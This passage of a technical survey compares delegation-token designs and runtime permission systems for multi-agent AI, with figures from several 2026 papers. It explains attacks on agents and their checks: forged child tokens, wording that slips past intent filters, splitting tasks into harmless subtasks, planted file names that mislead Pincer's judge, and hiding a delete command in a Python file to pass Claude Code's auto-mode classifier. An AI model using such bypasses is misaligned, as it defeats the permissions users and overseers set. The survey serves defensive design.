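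| The call arrives at 10:06 | 5 | The grandchild expired at 10:05 |

The 1,000-row claim is within the root's limit of 5,000, so comparing it only with the root would not have caught the violation. The database would reject this token even if the agent requested only ten rows, because the token is invalid. If the agent instead uses the valid 200-row token to request 300 rows, the chain passes the check and the request fails at step 8.

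The different parent is less obvious. The data agent might also hold a token from a separate job that allows 2,000 rows until 10:30. The 200-row grandchild fits within that token too, so checking the limits alone wouldn't reveal the swap. The query agent gains no extra rows, but the log would connect the search to the wrong job. If the assistant then withdrew the grant for the real job, the search could continue under the other one.

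Whether the fourth token is allowed depends on the draft. In Asor's draft, `del_max_depth` is the maximum number of tokens, so a value of 3 allows three. In Niyikiza's, it is the maximum number of delegations after the root, so the same value allows four tokens. A service following one draft could therefore reject a chain that a service following the other accepts.

Asor's depth check also fails to enforce a lower limit set partway down the chain. Suppose the assistant sets the data agent's maximum depth to 2 to stop it from delegating further. Step 4 confirms that 2 is no more than 3, but step 3 compares the chain's length only with the root's maximum, so the data agent can still create the grandchild. Niyikiza does enforce the lower limit, by checking each token's position against its parent's maximum and its own.

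The work can continue after the grandchild token expires at 10:05. The data agent's own token lasts until 10:15, so the agent can issue another grandchild token without contacting the server or the assistant.

### Which key signs a child token?

Asor's first step requires a valid signature on every token, but it specifies the signing key only for the root token.

Suppose a thief copies the data agent's token, along with the root, from a log file. The thief generates a new key pair and writes a child token that allows 500 rows until 10:15. The child names the thief's key as the holder's and includes the hash of the stolen token, which anybody with a copy can calculate. The thief signs the child with the new private key. If the database accepts any valid signature, the child passes step 1. The hash matches, the depth is fine, and the authority is no wider than the data agent's. The thief can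 even sign the DPoP proof, because the last token in the chain names the thief's key. Asor argues that a stolen token is useless without the private key it is bound to, but that is true only if the same key has to sign any child.

The holder of the parent token should sign the child token. The server signs the assistant's token, the assistant signs the data agent's, and the data agent signs the query agent's. Asor probably intends this, but a programmer who followed the eight steps literally wouldn't enforce it. The tokens also contain only a thumbprint of each holder's key, which isn't enough to verify a signature. The database would have to get the full key from somewhere else, such as the child's header, and check that its thumbprint matches the one in the parent. Adding this to step 1 would enforce the rule.

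Niyikiza's draft, which is a few months older, already has the rule. Each token contains its holder's full public key, and the child's signature must verify under the key in the parent. This is the first of six invariants that every chain has to satisfy:

```
I1  Delegation authority   child.iss = thumbprint(parent.cnf.jwk)
I2  Depth                  child.del_depth = parent.del_depth + 1
                           child.del_depth ≤ parent.del_max_depth
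I3  Lifetime               child.exp ≤ parent.exp
I4  Capability             tools(child) ⊆ tools(parent), with
                           argument limits at least as strict
I5  Linkage                child.par_hash = SHA-256(parent's signed content)
I6  Proof of possession    the proof for this call verifies
                           under leaf.cnf.jwk
```

`cnf.jwk` is the holder's public key, `iss` identifies whoever signed the token, and the leaf is the last token in the chain. The thief's child token now fails because it must be signed with the data agent's private key, and the thief has only a copy of the token.

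The hash in I5 is needed because the signature in I1 ties a child token only to the key of its parent's holder, and the data agent may use one key for several jobs. A grandchild token from one job would then have a valid signature for the other jobs too, and only the hash shows which token the data agent derived it from.

Unlike a DPoP proof, the proof in I6 also covers the tool's name and exact arguments, so somebody who intercepts a proof for sending the report to Alice cannot change the recipient to Bob. They might still resend the identical call, because the recommended clock tolerance leaves a proof usable for about a minute. A service whose calls have side effects, such as a mail service, therefore has to record which proofs it has already accepted, even though checking the chain requires no records.

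The IETF has endorsed neither draft. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has built an implementation. Niyikiza describes the capability rules in I4 as novel and says their formal verification is still in progress. Asor wants the two designs to converge.

### What older designs ask the verifier to hold

The idea of checking a chain of narrowing permissions is much older than AI agents. SPKI, set out in a 1999 IETF document, assigns permissions directly to public keys. A certificate passes some of one key's permissions to another key. The service keeps its own list of trusted keys and their permissions. To work out what the last key in a chain can do, it takes the overlap of the permissions and validity periods along the chain. This check requires public keys but no secrets.

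Macaroons, from 2014, use a keyed hash called an HMAC in place of signatures. The issuer has a secret key k and calculates a tag for each new macaroon. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a restriction by using the current tag as the key for the next one:

t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, restrictionᵢ)

If the assistant adds "read only", it calculates t₁ and passes on the restriction and t₁, but not t₀. The data agent can add more restrictions but cannot remove "read only", because that would require t₀, which nobody can calculate from t₁. The service verifies a macaroon by starting from k and recalculating every tag, so it has to hold k or ask another service that does. Anyone with k can also create new macaroons, so every verifier is a potential forger, as *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes. A company might accept that risk for its own services, but it is unlikely to give k to a partner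 firm.

When Niyikiza presented the draft on the OAuth group's mailing list, Neil Madden (2026) asked why it didn't simply use macaroons, and pointed out that the recipient of a narrowed macaroon never gets the broader one. In Niyikiza's design, by contrast, the query agent receives the assistant's root token as part of the chain, and that token remains valid. Madden asked what would stop an agent from using it.

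Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid deliberately, because an assistant may want to hand out several narrow tokens while still using its own. The query agent cannot use the root token because it doesn't have the assistant's private key. That answers the question as long as each agent keeps its key private. If two agents on the same machine share a key, either can use the other's tokens, so narrowing the child token achieves nothing. Niyikiza also confirmed that the target case was tokens crossing company boundaries, where a shared secret works worst.

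Biscuit still lets holders add restrictions but replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. A service needs only the issuer's public key and software that can evaluate rules in Datalog, a small logic language. Each delegation appends a signed block, and the service applies the restrictions in all of the blocks. If an agent leaves out the row limit, the earlier block still imposes it. Asor and Niyikiza avoid the logic language by using only comparisons that a service can make field by field, but this requires their tokens to repeat every limit. Niyikiza also notes that people commonly use Biscuit tokens without binding them to a holder's key, which lets a thief use a stolen token directly.

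### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's paper presents the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which turns Biscuit into a complete system for agents that use MCP and A2A. AIP uses a short signed JSON Web Token for a single step and a Biscuit token for longer chains. The Biscuit token's root block sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry and a maximum number of delegations. Each delegating agent appends a block with the recipient's identity, the recipient's narrower permissions and a reason for the delegation. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a record of the result and the cost, but by default this record is self-reported.

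An agent's identity can be a web address that leads to its public key, or the key itself. An assistant that starts a helper for a few minutes can generate a key for it and delegate to it without registering it first.

Prakash, the paper's author, tested the design on one Apple M3 Max computer. Checking a single-step token took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust implementation and 0.189 in the Python one. Token size and checking time grew steadily with the length of the chain. The first delegation added about 400 bytes, and each further one added 340 to 380. With five delegations, the token was just under 2.5 kilobytes in Rust and took 0.745 milliseconds to check, compared with 0.447 in Python. Prakash attributes the slower Rust result to its Biscuit library evaluating the rules more thoroughly. A difference in thoroughness is slightly worrying in a security check, but his conformance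 tests found that the two implementations accepted and rejected the same tokens.

He also ran two agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one delegating to the other. Over ten runs, creating, delegating and checking tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%. The model's text generation took nearly all of the rest. The agents communicated within one computer, so the figures leave out real network delays, including the time to fetch an issuer's public key from the web.

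For the security tests, Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each:

- using a tool that nobody had delegated
- delegating more times than the root allowed
- presenting an expired token
- checking a token against the wrong key
- leaving the reason for a delegation blank
- altering a token's contents

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. A system using ordinary signed tokens rejected 400, but missed the attempts that added an extra delegation or left the reason blank. A system with no authentication rejected none.

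These results show little more than that the implementations enforce their own rules. Repeating the same attack 100 times adds little to the first attempt, so this is closer to six tests than 600. The two attacks that only AIP caught break rules that AIP introduced. One of them leaves the reason field blank, and an ordinary token has no such field. An agent could also easily satisfy that rule by writing "work" every time. A comparison with Asor's or Niyikiza's chains would have been more informative, and Prakash lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work. He also acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone who captures it from replaying it before it expires.

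The performance figures are more convincing, because they measure ordinary cryptographic operations that should take about the same time on similar machines. Checking five delegations takes little time compared with a call to a language model. Token size could be more of a nuisance for the other designs. Niyikiza estimates 1 to 4 kilobytes per token, and many web servers reject headers longer than 4 to 8 kilobytes, so even a chain of two may have to be sent in the request body.

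### Checking offline or asking a server

A company can also route every delegation through a server that makes the comparison, as Token Exchange does. The database then receives one small token and doesn't need the chain. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) takes this approach and defines no new token format. A delegation server records who delegated what, so when someone withdraws a grant, the server can immediately refuse everything derived from that grant.

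Asor describes the online and offline designs as two halves of one system. A server that issued the 500-row token already has a record that the token's parent allowed 5,000 rows, so it doesn't need a hash of the parent or a repeated limit. Those fields let a service without access to the server reconstruct the same information.

The usual arguments for working offline are speed, availability and trust between organisations. Speed seems the weakest. Agents make many calls in quick succession, as Niyikiza notes, but if each one follows a second or more of text generation, a short trip to a nearby server adds little delay. Availability matters more, because if the server is down and the database refuses whatever it cannot confirm, every agent stops, whereas an offline chain keeps working until its tokens expire. Trust matters most when the agents belong to different companies. A partner firm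 that checks the chain itself needs the home company's public key but doesn't have to rely on that company's server to have made each comparison correctly.

Offline checking has drawbacks. If the assistant withdraws the data agent's grant at 10:02, a delegation server could refuse the next request, but a database with an old copy of the revocation list might keep accepting the data agent's token until 10:15. With offline checking, the delegation server has no record of how many tokens an agent issues. The data agent could issue fifty valid 200-row tokens, and only a system that keeps count across all of them could enforce a shared total. The chain also shows the receiving service how the work was divided and what each agent could do, which a company may not want a partner to see.

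Some designs combine the two. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), another IETF draft, has the authorization server attest to a record of each delegation inside the token. The recipient can then see how the authority reached the agent, but the server still has to take part in every delegation. Asor lets a company issue its chains through an online server, provided that the receiving service still checks the signatures, links, limits, depth and expiry itself. For a report going to a partner's document store, the company could then stop issuing tokens as soon as the manager withdraws her grant, and the partner could still catch a token that the company's server had made too broad.

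## What does a valid delegation chain leave unproved?

The query agent's request for 150 rows passes all eight of Asor's checks, but the checks don't show what the rows are for. The agent could be collecting figures for the manager's report or compiling a list of customers for Bob to call, and the database would accept either request. The checks also cover only that one chain. Other agents may be drawing on the same limit, or may hold permissions that become dangerous when combined with this one. If something goes wrong, the company needs evidence of who released which output and at whose request. A token issued before the work began can't contain that evidence.

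### Matching an action to its purpose

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, tries to carry the user's purpose along the chain. The design is for US federal agencies, where a claim for benefits might pass through an intake agent, a contractor's records agent and another agency's decision agent. Each delegation produces a token with nine fields:

τ = (id, src, dst, σ, ι, π, h, t, sig)

The fields src and dst are the delegating and receiving agents, σ is the set of permitted actions, and π is the set of compliance rules. The field h is a hash of the parent token, t is the expiry, and sig is the signature. The unusual field is ι, the intent, which holds a description of the task and a list of numbers representing its meaning.

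Agents can't sign these tokens themselves. They send each proposed delegation to a central service, which compares the new subtask with the user's original request. Comparing it only with the previous step would be risky, because small changes of meaning can add up over several delegations. The comparison has three stages:

1. A keyword filter rejects descriptions containing terms such as "exfiltrate" or "by race".
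2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. It classifies pairs of statements, here one saying that the agent does only tasks that support the goal and one saying what it is about to do.
3. If the model finds a contradiction, but the description contains a word such as "verify", "calculate" or "generate" and none of the forbidden terms, the service lets it through anyway.

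The last stage exists because the model tends to misclassify a change of topic as a contradiction. The stage also looks easy to exploit. "Generate a list of customers likely to leave, for Bob" contains an approved word and no forbidden one, so it would pass regardless of the model's output.

Two further checks don't involve intent. One blocks any call that isn't on a list of API operations derived from the agent's scope, and the other blocks any output whose type isn't on a second list. In Patil's example of a disability claim, the first check stops a records agent from sending data to an outside address. The agent then makes a permitted query but uses the result to produce a demographic profile. The second check blocks the profile because the agent may return only record data, summaries and counts.

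Patil tested the system on 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests. None of these configurations blocked a legitimate request:

| Checks in use | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Intent, with an off-the-shelf model | 20 of 150 |
| API operations | 130 of 150 |
| Output types | 20 of 150 |
| API operations and output types | 150 of 150 |
| All three | 150 of 150 |

The intent check therefore added nothing to the total, although it stopped some attacks before the agent received a token. It caught 20 attacks, the same number as in a category that Patil wrote to contain telltale keywords, so the keyword filter probably caught most of them.

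The off-the-shelf model caught only 1.7% of malicious requests written in the language of government delegation. After Patil trained it on 190 examples, repeatedly holding back a fifth for testing, it caught 88.3%. The paper also lists 88.3% as the trained model's score on the benchmark, but no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives that percentage, so it seems to come from the smaller test on held-back examples. When attackers carefully reworded their requests, the intent check caught only 3 of 23.

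Better training can't fully solve this. Patil wrote eight requests with both an innocent and a harmful reading, such as "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", which could mean community support or selling data to insurers. The off-the-shelf model flagged none of them, and the trained one flagged at most two. Patil argues from these examples that no deterministic program can judge intent from ordinary language without errors, and adds an analogy with a theorem about computer programs. The examples are more convincing than the analogy, and they prove more than Patil claims, because if the same words fit both purposes, a probabilistic model can't determine the purpose from the words alone either.

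Patil acknowledges designing both the defence and the benchmark, and building every attack category so that at least one check could catch it. An attacker who uses a permitted operation, returns a permitted type of output and describes the task innocently would still succeed, so the perfect score does not resolve the original problem of purpose. The result is still useful because it shows that explicit permissions, in the form of narrow lists of operations and outputs, stopped many attacks without anyone having to interpret the agent's intentions.

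The scheme also depends heavily on the central service, and every guarantee fails if somebody compromises it. The service signs tokens with an HMAC, which causes the same problem for a partner firm as macaroons do.

### Two agents and one kettle

Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for one kettle. The agent passes the job to two purchasing agents, A and B, each allowed to buy at most one. Both tokens are valid, but together the agents can buy two kettles. Zhou and Zhang use two purchasing agents in this way to show that individual limits don't preserve a shared one. If the customer's limit is L and the agents' limits are a and b, attenuation requires

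a ≤ L and b ≤ L

but the customer needs

a + b ≤ L

The shopping agent could satisfy this by giving A the whole allowance and B none, but then B couldn't buy a kettle if A's shop ran out. A shop that receives A's chain also can't see B's, so it has to trust that the shopping agent divided the allowance properly.

A shared record of the remaining allowance is more flexible, provided that agents do more than look at it before buying. Both could read "one left" before either had placed an order. Checking the allowance and reserving part of it have to be one indivisible operation:

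```
reserve(grant, operation, quantity):
    if the grant is revoked, refuse
    if this operation already has a reservation, return it
    if remaining < quantity, refuse
    remaining = remaining - quantity
    record the operation as pending
```

If A and B call this at the same moment, the record handles one call completely before it starts the other. Here is what happens if A gets there first and its order then times out:

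| Event | Allowance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer permits one purchase | 1 | |
| A reserves it as operation K1 | 0 | Purchase pending |
| B tries to reserve one | 0 | Refused |
| A sends the order, but no reply arrives | 0 | Outcome unknown |
| A retries with the identifier K1 | 0 | The shop recognises the order and doesn't repeat it |
| The shop confirms the order | 0 | Purchase complete |

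This protection depends on the shop detecting duplicates, and it fails if A retries in a different form, as the assistant might when its report times out.

The reservation blocks some of these changed retries. If A starts again under the identifier K2, it needs a new reservation, and none is left. But if the customer had allowed up to five kettles, intending to start with one, the second attempt could reserve and buy another kettle without exceeding the limit. To prevent this, software outside the model would have to recognise that K1 and K2 are attempts at the same purchase, which again means interpreting what the agent is trying to do.

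Even with a stable identifier, an unknown outcome is hard to handle. If the system returns A's reservation to the pool after the timeout, B can buy a second kettle while the first is on its way. If the system keeps the reservation, an order that never arrived could block the purchase permanently. As with the report, somebody has to find out what happened. But Zhou and Zhang note that only some services can report an outcome or cancel a pending request, so the recovery rules must depend on the service. Although a refund can make up for an extra kettle, a confidential report can't be recalled once it has reached the wrong person.

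All this assumes that every purchase requires a reservation. If a shop accepts A's token directly and never consults the shared record, the limit has no effect. Purely offline checking therefore cannot enforce a shared limit.

### Harmless permissions that combine

In 1976, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled how access rights spread through a system. Their model is a table with a row for each principal, a column for each resource, and the principal's rights to that resource in each cell. A fixed set of commands changes the table, such as a command that might let a file's owner give somebody else permission to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't previously contain it.

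No algorithm can decide, for every possible system of this kind, whether a given right can leak. The proof resembles Shi and colleagues' argument about the delete command. It uses a system that leaks the right only if an arbitrary program eventually stops.

It may still be possible to analyse a particular system. The question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table, or if no command can create new principals or resources. In the second case, the table has finitely many possible states, so a program could in principle check them all.

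The take-grant model is a restricted system with a much faster test for whether a right can spread to a given principal. It represents principals and resources as points in a graph, with arrows for the rights that one has over another. A principal with a "take" right over another point can copy any right that point holds, and a principal with a "grant" right over another point can give that point any right the principal holds. Principals can also create new objects and remove rights. The test runs in time proportional to the size of the graph.

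The answer can still be surprising. Suppose the assistant has a take right over a helper, so that it can pick up the helper's work, and the helper has no rights over the assistant. Rights seem able to move only towards the assistant. But if the two cooperate, they can also move the other way:

1. The helper creates a folder and holds take and grant rights over it.
2. The assistant takes the helper's grant right over the folder.
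3. The assistant uses it to put its own right to read customer records into the folder.
4. The helper takes that right from the folder.

The token chains in the previous section are also restricted. Attenuation prevents an agent whose authority comes from a single root token from gaining permissions outside that token, but an agent may hold tokens from several roots. Both classical models also track rights rather than information. If the data agent emails customer rows to an agent that can't read the database, the second agent has the data even though no right has leaked.

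*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden result together when neither can reach it alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities. Suppose one agent can read survey answers filed under customer numbers, and another can read the list that matches numbers to names. Together they can tell who gave each answer:

answers AND names → identified answers

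A graph that links capabilities only in pairs can't represent this rule, because neither capability leads to the result without the other. The paper concludes that checking agents individually gives no formal guarantee about the whole system, and that better component design can't fix this. The second claim seems too strong, because a company could deny every agent access to the list of names, though some useful work might then become impossible. Once somebody has written the rules down, checking the agents together is fairly simple. A program pools their capabilities and applies the rules until nothing new appears.

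In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, all three implementations could judge individual calls when they had the relevant facts. When the researchers removed the rules linking data sources to destinations, the system still judged single calls correctly but failed to block forbidden combinations. Evaluating the rules took negligible time compared with running the language model. The harder work was designing the rules, adding exceptions for legitimate behaviour and checking the resulting decisions.

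One way to carry such rules along a chain is to put forbidden combinations in each agent's scope. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines a scope S by its resources R, action types A, data classifications D and prohibited pairs of actions X. Combining two scopes during delegation gives

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An action is available only if both scopes allow it, and a prohibition in either scope still applies. If the manager forbids combining "read complaints" with "send external mail", no agent further down the chain can remove that restriction.

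The assistant could still give the complaints to one agent and the mail tool to another, so that neither performs both actions. Catching this requires a shared history of all the agents' actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that the guarantee in *Bounded Agents* also assumes adequate restrictions and decisions made one at a time, much as the kettle purchase needed an indivisible reservation. If "send external mail" covers both Alice and Bob, a rule can't block mail to one without blocking mail to the other. Finer action types would solve that, but someone would have to list more pairs.

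Valid chains can also interfere with each other through shared data. In five of Patil's 50 tests with two chains, one chain's update to a citizen's record undermined an assumption the other relied on. To handle this, Patil's service tracks which chains have read each resource and rechecks those chains when the resource changes.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for dangerous combinations before the agents run. The method first finds pairs of agents that can exchange messages, or in which one can write something that the other reads. It then measures how far apart their resources are in the company's hierarchy:

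distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. If the largest relevant distance reaches a chosen threshold, the method draws an arrow to show that one agent can influence the other.

In Parisel's example, a requesting agent writes to a review queue, and another agent reads the queue and approves releases. The requesting agent can also write a Finance report, and the approving agent can read an Engineering policy. Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1, and F is 1.75. The distance is therefore 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875, which meets the threshold. The method flags the pair because the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own access.

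The threshold was also 0.21875, because Parisel had set it at the distance between Finance and Engineering. The example therefore shows how the calculation works, but not whether it identifies real dangers. The method would also have missed the same conflict of interest if all the resources had been in Finance's controls unit, because the distance would have been at most 0.014, too small for an arrow. Parisel presents the method as a way to choose configurations for review, and an arrow doesn't prove that an attack is possible.

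Tallam considers the general problem of agents combining results in unauthorised ways unsolved, partly because agents discover new sources as they work and nobody has formally specified how a neural network will combine them. Tallam cites one attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. According to Tallam, a monitor that tracked which earlier results contributed to each action raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

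### Proving who delegated what

Suppose the assistant sends approved records to an analysis agent at the partner firm and gets back an analysis with invented figures. The company wants to know whether the partner's agent produced them and whether anyone at the company had asked it to. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) compares several ways to record this information.

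In their simplest secure design, the software around the partner's agent hashes the agent's exact output and signs a record containing that hash and a hash of the assistant's record, which links the two records into a list. As long as every key stays secret, anyone who edits an earlier record, moves a record to another list or removes one from the middle will break a hash or signature. Each record states its depth, so a verifier can detect an incomplete list.

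This proves that the partner's software signed for the output and named the company's assistant as the source of the job, but not that the company agreed. A thief who steals the partner's key could invent an analysis, calculate the hash of any company record they have seen and sign a new record that names the company's record as its parent. The signature and hashes would be correct, and the company would appear to have requested work that it knew nothing about.

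Liu and Yu also test a Merkle chain, which summarises all the earlier records in one hash. The thief can calculate that hash too, so it doesn't help. Their solution is for both organisations to sign the same statement:

τ = (label, hash of the parent's record, child's record)

signatures = (Sign_company(τ), Sign_partner(τ))

The label prevents anyone from reusing the signatures in another protocol. A thief with only the partner's key can't produce the company's signature, so the verifier rejects the invented delegation. The thief can't reuse an old company signature either, because changing anything in the child's record changes τ.

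Niyikiza's tokens would also stop this thief, because they require the parent's signature. However, the company signs them before the work begins. The co-signed record also includes a hash of the output, so it links the delegation to one particular result. The company's signature doesn't show that anyone there has checked the result.

Liu and Yu altered records in 27,000 tests, and their verifier accepted none of the invalid records. This is evidence that the program follows its rules, although the researchers chose the types of alteration in advance. They also ran 30 tasks with each design on one computer, using a local language model. Tasks averaged 771 milliseconds without records, 826 with the signed list and 813 with co-signing. Co-signing requires more work than the list, so its lower average is probably noise from the model's response times. Both designs seem to add little time, but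 the test did not include public network delays.

A delegation fails if the parent's system is offline, doesn't respond or refuses to co-sign. The design also assumes that the software around each agent signs what the agent released, and that attackers can't add their own keys to the list of trusted organisations. A thief with two organisations' keys can invent a delegation between them. An organisation can also still rewrite the last part of a chain if all the agents in that part are its own.

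Even an accurate list of delegations may not establish what each agent was allowed to do. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), which tested multi-agent systems on 840 delegation graphs, found that tracking delegations and attributing permissions are separate capabilities. For an audit, Tallam wants a record of the user's initial authority, the authority each delegation transferred, the authorisation for every data access and the results agents combined. A reviewer should be able to judge this without looking up current permissions, which may have changed.

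These records also have to be accurate. Tallam reports that software on one business platform returned a success code when users entered a shared workspace, even if the step that restricted their session to that workspace had failed. Their later actions then ran without the restriction. No attacker was involved, and a signed copy of that success code would still have had a valid signature.

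## Which systems infer permissions from observed behaviour?

Some systems use records of what an agent did to decide what it may do next, as well as for audits. A program that reads the mail log could grant authority through an emergent permission by letting a twelfth copy of a report go to Bob. It could instead recommend a grant by asking the manager whether to add him. If the grant also covered Carol, another of Alice's colleagues, and the assistant had never written to her, the program could narrow the grant by removing her. Narrowing the grant might delay some later work, but it can't give the assistant new authority.

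### Policies written from activity logs

Administrators often give a new program more permissions than it needs, because they don't yet know which ones it will use. A policy generator can clean this up later. It reads the program's activity log for a set period, collects the operations and resources that appear there, and drafts a policy that allows only those. If G is the set of permissions the program held and U is the set of operations it attempted, the simplest draft is

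P = G ∩ U

The intersection leaves out anything the program tried to do without permission.

Suppose the assistant could read, edit and delete every customer record, but in 90 days it read forty and edited or deleted none. The draft would drop the edit and delete permissions. The generator also needs a rule for how far to generalise read access. Allowing only those forty records would stop the assistant from opening a forty-first, so a practical draft might let it read the whole folder, including records it has never opened.

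Applying this draft to the assistant's own grant only narrows the grant, provided the generalising stays within G. If an administrator uses the draft to set up a second agent, it is only a recommendation until she approves it. The case for narrowing is strong because unused permissions do nothing for the program but could help an attacker, and finding them doesn't require predicting the program's behaviour. The method suits programs that repeat the same few operations, which agents often don't do.

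*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a shift from setting permissions in advance to narrowing them while an agent runs. It covers AgenTRIM, which checks what an agent's tools can do before deployment and then filters the available tools at each step, and PAuth, which derives limits from the wording of the task and so doesn't depend on past behaviour. The paper notes that there is no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues that tests should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. That seems right, because a test that counted only blocked attacks would give a perfect score to a filter that removed every tool.

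### Classifiers that approve each call

Coding agents usually run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with a policy file that lists what they may use. When an agent needs something outside that list, it asks the user. *Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can send many of these questions to a classifier instead. In this "auto mode", the classifier allows proposed tool calls that it classifies as safe and blocks the others.

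The classifier grants authority for only one call at a time. This is only loosely an emergent permission, because the classifier evaluates the current call and doesn't learn from the user's history. At its best, auto mode spares the user constant interruptions without adding permanent entries to the policy file. It can also take into account circumstances that a fixed rule would miss, such as whether a delete command would remove a temporary folder the agent has just created or the user's photographs.

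According to Rathee and colleagues, auto mode works well in ordinary use, but a separate stress test found that it let most unsafe operations through. In their example, the classifier blocks a command that deletes everything in a folder, but allows the agent to run an innocently named Python file containing the same command. The classifier also can't learn that a particular user considers an action routine, so if it keeps blocking `git push`, which uploads code to a shared repository, the user has to edit the policy file by hand.

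### Pincer and its digital twin

Pincer addresses both problems by controlling access to files and other resources, and by learning from the user's history. A second language model, the "digital twin", decides whether the agent may read or write each file it requests, and any access granted ends with the task. The operating system enforces these decisions however the agent tries to open a file, so the agent can't get around them by hiding a command in a Python script.

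The twin keeps the user's past and current prompts, along with any permissions the user granted. Rathee and colleagues found that these weren't enough to work out the least access a task needs. "Summarize my tax documents" doesn't identify the relevant files. Pincer therefore takes access patterns from the agent's logs and attaches them to each prompt:

```
"Summarize my tax documents"
Read: /taxes/w2.txt, /taxes/return2025.txt
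```

The twin can now infer that tax work usually involves the `/taxes` folder. But the log includes accesses that the classifier or the twin allowed, as well as those the user approved, and an attacker may have chosen some of the file names. For example, an attacker could add `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a code repository that the user shares. When the user next asks for a tax summary, both the agent and the twin could mistake the file for a misplaced tax return.

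Pincer therefore treats access patterns as untrusted and scrambles each part of a file path with a secret key. The two tax files might become `7be1/c04d` and `7be1/91fa`, which shows the twin that they share a folder but hides their names. The attacker's file becomes an unreadable name in a folder that tax tasks don't normally use.

Scrambling names doesn't help with a rule such as "open a file only if it contains no secrets", which requires the twin to read the contents. To limit the influence of those contents, the twin votes three times:

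1. The first vote uses the user's prompts and permissions, the scrambled access patterns and the scrambled request.
2. The second adds the file's contents, the agent's reason for wanting it and earlier requests from the same session.
3. The third uses the same information as the first, plus a policy that the twin drafted when the task began.

The agent gets access only if all three votes are in favour. Malicious text in a file may win the second vote, but it doesn't reach the first. The third is meant to catch a task that gradually expands. The twin drafts its policy from the real file names, which an attacker can influence, and Pincer scrambles the names afterwards. Rathee and colleagues accept this risk because real names are informative, and report that using them cut successful attacks from 40% to 20%.

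Pincer provably never grants a request that the first vote alone would refuse, because it requires all three votes. The proof doesn't show that the first vote is correct.

The researchers tested Pincer on invented histories for a software developer and a litigator, with 138 attacks and 161 legitimate tasks in total. They compared it with a judge that had no history, a judge that had the history but no protection from untrusted text, and Conseca+, which fixes a policy at the start of each task. These are the percentages of requests that each system granted when the agent made the request in question:

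| System | Developer, harmful | Developer, legitimate | Litigator, harmful | Litigator, legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without history | 48.9 | 98.1 | 30.9 | 93.7 |
| Judge with unprotected history | 61.9 | 98.1 | 32.6 | 96.2 |
| Conseca+ | 63.5 | 91.3 | 16.0 | 98.1 |
| Pincer | 28.4 | 89.7 | 8.1 | 90.9 |

In the developer test, the judge with an unprotected history granted more harmful requests than the judge without one, but did not grant more legitimate ones. For the litigator, the judge with the history granted slightly more legitimate requests and about as many harmful ones. The comparison supports Pincer's decision to distrust the access patterns, although the judges also differed in other ways.

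Pincer was clearly the safest of the four, but it still granted over a quarter of the harmful requests in the developer test and refused about a tenth of the legitimate ones. The protected baselines used about two to five times as many tokens as an agent with no protection, and Pincer added a further two to three times. The researchers expect to reduce token use by batching requests and summarising the twin's memory.

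Pincer grants authority. If the twin repeatedly refuses something the agent needs, it can ask the user, but otherwise it decides alone.

### Predicting what a user would choose

Pincer is based on the assumption that people make similar decisions in similar situations. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether this makes their choices predictable. They recruited 205 people in the US through the research recruitment website Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. The participants imagined training a personal assistant to handle their data in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Each person answered 20 permission questions, five of which included data that the task didn't need.

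Many participants were consistent within a type of task. About 85% would allow everything or refuse everything in entertainment and smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% would do so in shopping, finance and travel. Participants also often agreed with each other, and about 70% of pairs who saw the same requests agreed on at least 60% of them.

The prediction system combines OpenAI's o3-mini model with collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations. The model's prompt contains a description of the user, including age range, education and attitudes to privacy, and examples of the user's earlier decisions. Collaborative filtering finds people who made similar choices and predicts what this user would do. When confidence in that prediction is high enough, the system adds it to the prompt as another example.

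Wu and colleagues tested the system on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, leaving each question out of the examples when they tested on it. The system predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. This is substantially better than the 69.3% that a program would have scored by always answering "share", which participants chose in 5,244 cases. But the system also predicted "share" for 15.2% of the decisions to withhold data, or about 350 decisions.

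Data on earlier decisions made the predictions much more accurate. Without any, accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than always answering "share". It rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries, and to 85.1% with the full history of four to sixteen queries. This is probably the best argument for the approach, because a user could train the assistant fairly quickly.

The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy when the system answers only above a stricter confidence threshold, which it reaches on just 25.9% of the 7,563 decisions. It would decide about 1,960, get about 110 of them wrong and leave the other 5,600 to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of decisions, but it can't handle types of data it hasn't seen before.

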